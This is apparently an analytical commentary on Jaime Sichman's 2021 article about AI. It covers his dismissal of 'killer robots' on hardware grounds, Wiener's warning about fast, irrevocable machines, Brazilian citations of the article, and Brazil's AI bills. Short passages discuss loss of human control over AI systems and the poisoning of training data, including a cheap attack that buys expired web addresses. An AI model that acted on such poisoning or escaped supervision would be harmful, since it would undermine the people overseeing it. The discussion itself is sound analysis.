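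Carvalho and Sichman also differ on the more distant risks. Carvalho quotes the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines and surpass human intelligence. Good also thought people should sometimes take science fiction seriously. Sichman gives readers a reason not to worry about these risks.

### Could silicon produce a dangerous machine?

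Sichman argues that current technology couldn't produce robots that annihilate the human race, quoting a piece he wrote for *Jornal da USP* in 2016 with Fabio Cozman and Claudio Pinhanez, who by 2021 were leading USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence. They wrote that silicon would remain the basis of computing for decades, and that a computer with the processing capacity of a human brain would have to be at least a thousand times faster than the fastest then in existence. It would use about as much energy as a hydroelectric plant produces and need as much air conditioning as a skyscraper. They thought silicon technology was unlikely ever to fit all that into a robot.

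The power figure follows from the speed figure. China's Sunway TaihuLight, which became the world's fastest computer in June 2016, performed 9.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on the standard test and drew about 15 megawatts. A thousand of them would draw about 15 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of Itaipu, the dam on Brazil's border with Paraguay.

It is much less clear that a brain needs a thousand TaihuLights. Sichman gives no source for the number, and published estimates differ enormously because they are for different things. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. By that estimate, TaihuLight already had about 90 times the necessary speed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that imitating the brain's electrical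 activity in detail would take about 10²² operations a second, or more than 100,000 TaihuLights. The 2016 figure falls between the two and is defensible for a fairly detailed simulation of a brain, but a machine doesn't need to simulate a brain to do the same work.

Hardware has also improved since 2016. The last column shows the power needed to match the computing capacity of a thousand TaihuLights at each machine's efficiency.

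| Fastest computer | Operations a second | Power | Power for 1,000 TaihuLights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaihuLight (June 2016) | 9.3 × 10¹⁶ | 15 MW | 15 GW |
| Fugaku (early 2021) | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 30 MW | 6.3 GW |
| El Capitan (November 2025) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 30 MW | 1.5 GW |

By this measure, the fastest supercomputer of 2025 was still about 50 times too slow. But precision matters little for neural networks, so AI companies use chips that do less precise arithmetic much faster. The 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that the company xAI installed in Memphis in 2024 have a combined peak of about 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, roughly a thousand times TaihuLight's speed. They need around 150 megawatts, which is still the output of a small hydroelectric plant.

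The larger weakness is the assumption that a machine must match a brain to be dangerous. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already rejected it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he argued that machines often outdo people at particular tasks by being faster and more precise, without being more intelligent. Sichman takes his list from a paper by Dietterich and Horvitz but leaves out their point that an autonomous system in charge of a large weapons system, a major part of the world's financial markets or equipment for synthesising biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

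These systems also don't need a computer inside a robot, because a program in a data centre can send instructions over a network to a drone, a trading account or a laboratory. Sichman quotes another passage from the 2016 piece, just before the one on robots, which mentions military drones and programs that command large investments on stock exchanges around the world. The piece's three authors counted these among AI's successes.

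Part of their scepticism still holds. Silicon remains far from producing a self-contained robot with a brain's abilities and a brain's power consumption, about 20 watts. Computing speed is also not the same as ability, and Dietterich and Horvitz thought that a runaway "intelligence explosion" conflicted with what was known about the limits of algorithms. A machine that depends on a power station and an enormous cooling system is also hard to hide and, in principle, easy to switch off.

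Those who fear loss of control can answer that people must know they need to switch a machine off. Wiener pointed out that they may find this out too late if the machine works faster than its operators can follow. Copies of a program can also run in many places, and a business or an army that relies on the program will be reluctant to stop it. On balance, the 2016 argument is a good reply to films about killer robots but a poor one to the worry that people will hand important decisions to systems they can't supervise. Dietterich and Horvitz thought the chance of losing control might be very small and far in the future, but they wanted computer scientists to investigate it "via any pathway", a request that Sichman also omits.

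He was not the only one to base his argument on the material computers are made of. *Por que ainda não saímos da era da inteligência artificial fraca*, a 2022 article from the São Paulo business school Insper, quotes an interviewee who calls the fear unfounded because silicon forms fewer kinds of chemical bond than carbon. Cozman has since become more careful about prediction in general. Costa and Cozman (2024) write that forecasts about AI have become riskier, even for research, which usually takes longer to mature than products.

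### Wiener's warning

Sichman ends the article with a sentence from Wiener's 1960 paper: if people use a machine whose operation they can't effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. The translation is fair, but Sichman replaces the middle of the sentence with an ellipsis and leaves out the end. In the missing middle, Wiener says people can't interfere because the action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it is over. At the end, he adds "and not merely a colorful imitation of it" after the purpose people really want.

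The shortened warning sounds like advice about choosing goals carefully. The full version is also about time and information, so it supports Sichman's safeguards better. A travel agent that waits for confirmation slows the action down, and a system that explains itself gives people the data they need to intervene.

Wiener wrote this when computers were tiny by the standards of 2016. His evidence included a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He also used the sorcerer's apprentice, 55 years before Dietterich and Horvitz, and added the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The factory makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

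Sichman can consistently dismiss murderous robots while worrying about badly chosen goals, because these are different dangers. But Wiener thought badly chosen goals could lead to catastrophe as well as small accidents. He expected that armies might use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack, and that they would have to train them on war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to provide the data. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

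## How Brazilian authors have used the article since 2021

At least two Brazilian papers cite Sichman's article, one by school students and their teacher and the other by business researchers. Both cite it in their introductions for general statements about AI, and neither disputes anything he wrote.

### A description of AI and a warning about attacks

*A Relação entre a Informática Interdisciplinar e a Inteligência Artificial* (Caruso, Cecconello et al., 2026) cites Sichman twice. Six of its seven authors were secondary students taking a technical computing course in Osório, in the far south of Brazil, and the seventh was the teacher who coordinated the project. They wanted to learn how to write a scientific article, and chose to collect examples of AI tools for nine areas of knowledge and nine sectors, such as banks and restaurants.

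The students first cite Sichman for the idea that AI mainly solves problems and performs tasks that, until recently, only humans performed. Sichman, following Rich and Knight, wrote about tasks that people currently do better, so a task no longer qualifies once machines master it. The students' version differs considerably, because a task starts to qualify at that point. Their wording fits machines that prove theorems better, but it drops his second criterion, that conventional computing has no viable algorithm for the task. Without that criterion, a payroll program would have counted as AI when it first replaced a clerk.

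The students' second citation is for the claim that AI research and investment are constantly growing. Sichman did describe generous funding in 2021, but as a high point in a cycle that had already included two AI winters, which the students leave out. They are right that investment has kept growing, but a 2021 article can't be evidence of growth after that year.

In the same paragraph, Caruso and colleagues call BIA, the bank Bradesco's virtual assistant, "an AI" (translated) created to help customers. Sichman had advised against this usage. He would have called BIA a system that uses AI techniques, though he predicted that this wording would have less appeal.

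Silva, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) reviewed management research on AI in *Inteligência Artificial nos Negócios*. In the introduction, they cite Sichman's article for the point that AI is as vulnerable to cyberattack as any other software, and that adversaries can change how a system behaves by manipulating its training data. The article is not part of the research they reviewed. In August 2023 they searched the database SPELL for documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title (in Portuguese), found 28, discarded three and analysed the ten most recent, all from 2022 or 2023.

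Silva and colleagues credit this to Sichman alone, but he took it from a 2015 American opinion piece by Dietterich and Horvitz. Readers will probably mistake it for a Brazilian expert's assessment from 2021. Neither piece reports an experiment, and much better evidence was available by 2024. In 2023, for example, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have tampered with 0.01% of a large collection of training images for 60 dollars, by buying expired web addresses that the collection still pointed to.

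The students do the same with Rich and Knight, whom they don't mention. Sichman names his sources in both cases, so the citing authors could easily have credited them. This shortcut is common with introductory articles, which people often cite like textbooks.

### The unused half of the article

Neither paper uses Sichman's own classification of autonomy, his work on sanctions, or his account of responsible AI. Silva and colleagues want algorithms that people can inspect and that are hard to manipulate, but they cite a 2019 article by Piteira, Aparicio and Costa for this.

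In *Os perigos da rápida evolução das Inteligências Artificiais*, Souza, Souza and Dias (2025) conclude that fears about AI concern its autonomy more than AI itself, and mention autonomous weapons and manipulative marketing. Their reference list omits Sichman's article, though it includes Carvalho's from the same issue of *Estudos Avançados*. Sichman's distinction between a machine that copes alone with its surroundings and one that chooses whose goals to serve would have helped them, because a weapon could have the first kind of autonomy without the second.

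Souza and colleagues' search method may explain part of this. They searched titles and abstracts for English phrases such as "Risks of Artificial Intelligence", chose 69 articles and kept nine. Sichman's title doesn't contain any of the phrases, even in translation. But they also cite Carvalho, who isn't among the nine, so they had another way of finding Brazilian work. Carvalho also covers more of the dangers of AI, which suits an author who wants a single reference for them.

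### Two official documents without a citation

Viegas and Ferraz (2024) don't mention Sichman in the text, notes or references of *Desafios do Direito diante dos problemas decorrentes da ascensão da Inteligência Artificial*, discussion paper 327 of the Senate's legislative advisory service. According to the paper, it doesn't represent the Senate's official position.

Their first definition of AI describes systems that use language, abstractions and concepts to solve problems previously reserved for humans, and that improve themselves. It sounds a little like Sichman's, but this is no evidence that they had read him, because the wording is nearly that of the 1955 Dartmouth proposal and they credit John McCarthy with first using the term in this sense.

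Viegas and Ferraz are mainly concerned with who should pay when an AI system causes harm. If an ordinary robot or connected device malfunctions, they argue, somebody can check the program and correct it, but AI makes its own decisions, so it is hard to find a responsible human. The candidates include whoever designed, financed, operated, maintained or owned the system, and perhaps all of them in different shares.

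They also consider a new legal category, the "digital person", modelled on the legal personality of companies. They see two obstacles: a purely Brazilian rule would be a poor fit for a worldwide technology, and a company, unlike an AI system, is wholly under human control. They hope mainly that the courts, above all the Supreme Court, will apply constitutional principles such as human dignity, because they think economic interests can sway legislators and governments too easily.

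The article would have been useful to them here. They rely on Ronald Dworkin's view that people are responsible only for what they control, and they treat an autonomous system as outside that control. But Sichman quotes Dignum's point that designers have to build autonomy into a system. A travel company that lets its program buy tickets without asking has made a choice, and a court could hold it responsible for that even if nobody could have predicted which ticket the program would buy. This makes the gap in responsibility much smaller, though it doesn't settle how to divide liability between the designer and the owner.

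The second document is *Recomendações para o avanço da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a report by the Academia Brasileira de Ciências, the national academy of sciences. Sichman is not in its bibliography of 28 items or among its 16 drafters. His absence is weak evidence about his standing, because the bibliography also omits the 2021 dossier articles by Cozman and Carvalho, who were both drafters.

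The Academia Brasileira de Ciências agrees with Sichman on some points. Like him, it wanted a proper debate about AI that included scientists of proven competence and was not confined to one committee. It also feared that some of the public would fixate on dangers closer to science fiction than to reality. Sichman, Cozman and Pinhanez had similarly dismissed killer robots in 2016.

Sichman and the academy emphasize different points about regulation. Sichman reports with approval Dignum's call for regulation and certification of developers. The academy wanted lawmakers to justify each restriction and explain why existing laws were not enough, and it hoped no rule would limit Brazilian research.

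Sichman points to a British programme of 16 centres meant to train 1,000 doctoral students in AI. One in London specialises in safe and trusted AI, and another in Bath specialises in accountable, responsible and transparent AI. The academy also recommended multidisciplinary centres and an agency that would spend about one billion reais a year for five years. By its figures, Brazil produced fewer than 400 doctorates in all of computing in 2016, so a programme on the British scale would be a very large step.

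### Brazil's strategy and its two bills

Brazil's science ministry issued a national AI strategy in April 2021, the month the article appeared, which was too late for Sichman to discuss it. By then, Bill 21/2020, the first major attempt at a general AI law, had been in Congress for over a year.

The Chamber of Deputies passed that bill in September 2021. It consisted mostly of principles, and the Senate appointed a commission of jurists in 2022 to prepare a more substantial bill. The commission's draft became bill 2338/2023.

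Sichman's article uses "agent" to mean an AI system, while bill 21/2020 uses "AI agent" to mean a person or organisation that develops or operates one. *A regulação da inteligência artificial e novos contornos* (2021) explains that the bill created this legal figure and raised the question of its liability for what AI does autonomously.

In *Paradigma jurídico-político-econômico-administrativo do Estado Moderno*, a law dissertation at the University of Brasília, Oliveira Neto (2023) compared both bills with three other texts. He rated each on how well it fitted his model of a democratic state and theories of "responsive" regulation. In the best-known of these theories, regulators begin with persuasion and move to heavier penalties only if an organisation keeps breaking the rules.

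| Text | Democratic state | Responsive regulation |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation on AI (2019) | Satisfactory | Fair |
| Bill 21/2020 | Low | Fair |
| Rules for AI in the courts (2020) | Low | Fair |
| National AI strategy (2021) | Satisfactory | Fair |
| Bill 2338/2023 | Exemplary | Exemplary |

Bill 21/2020 got a low mark because it relied too much on self-regulation, and the court rules got one because they relied mainly on command and control. Oliveira Neto devised the indicators himself and applied them to the wording of the texts, so the marks are a better measure of agreement with his theory than of protection for the public. Still, responsive regulation is close to the sanctioning model of Nardin and colleagues, which Sichman cites, because in both the enforcer looks at past behaviour before choosing a penalty.

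The Senate approved an amended version of bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which also had to approve it before it could become law. Polla (2025), in *Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, describes Brazil's legislative proposals on AI as still under discussion.

The student paper *Responsabilidade Ética no Desenvolvimento e Uso de Inteligências Artificiais* (Brisolla and Carlson Filho, 2025) reports that the bill sets stricter duties in sensitive areas such as health, public security and education. It also says the bill bans real-time facial recognition, but the Senate's text allows exceptions, including searches for missing people.

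### The bill and the article's safeguards

As introduced in 2023, the bill gave people affected by AI systems the right to an explanation, to contest important decisions, and to human involvement. The Senate later limited these rights to high-risk systems. Sichman's safeguards are similar, but there is no sign that the drafters took anything from him. Brazil's 2018 data protection law already let people request a review of fully automated decisions, including credit decisions, but it didn't require a human to do the review.

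Sichman, summarising Dignum, wants a system to explain its decisions to its users and others it interacts with. The right to an explanation in the 2023 text covered more people, because it included anyone affected by a decision, such as a person refused a loan who had spoken only to a clerk and never used the bank's program. The bank had 15 days to answer, extendable once by another 15.

Sichman is vaguer about contesting decisions. He notes that people can sometimes appeal today, but doesn't say that systems in which AI makes the decisions must allow appeals. The bill would make appealing a right.

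Sichman's travel agent asks before it buys, whereas a right to review helps only after the decision. A later review may be enough for a refused loan, since the bank can still lend the money, but it probably comes too late for a non-refundable ticket, where Wiener's warning about fast, irrevocable action applies. The bill also provides for human supervision while a high-risk system is running, which is closer to what Sichman and Wiener had in mind. However, booking a holiday is unlikely to count as high-risk.

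The penalties also fall on different parties. Sichman wants mechanisms that can sanction software agents when they misbehave, while the bill would fine companies up to 2% of their Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. The two approaches are compatible, and the bill may even encourage companies to adopt such mechanisms, because fines would give them a good reason to control their own programs.
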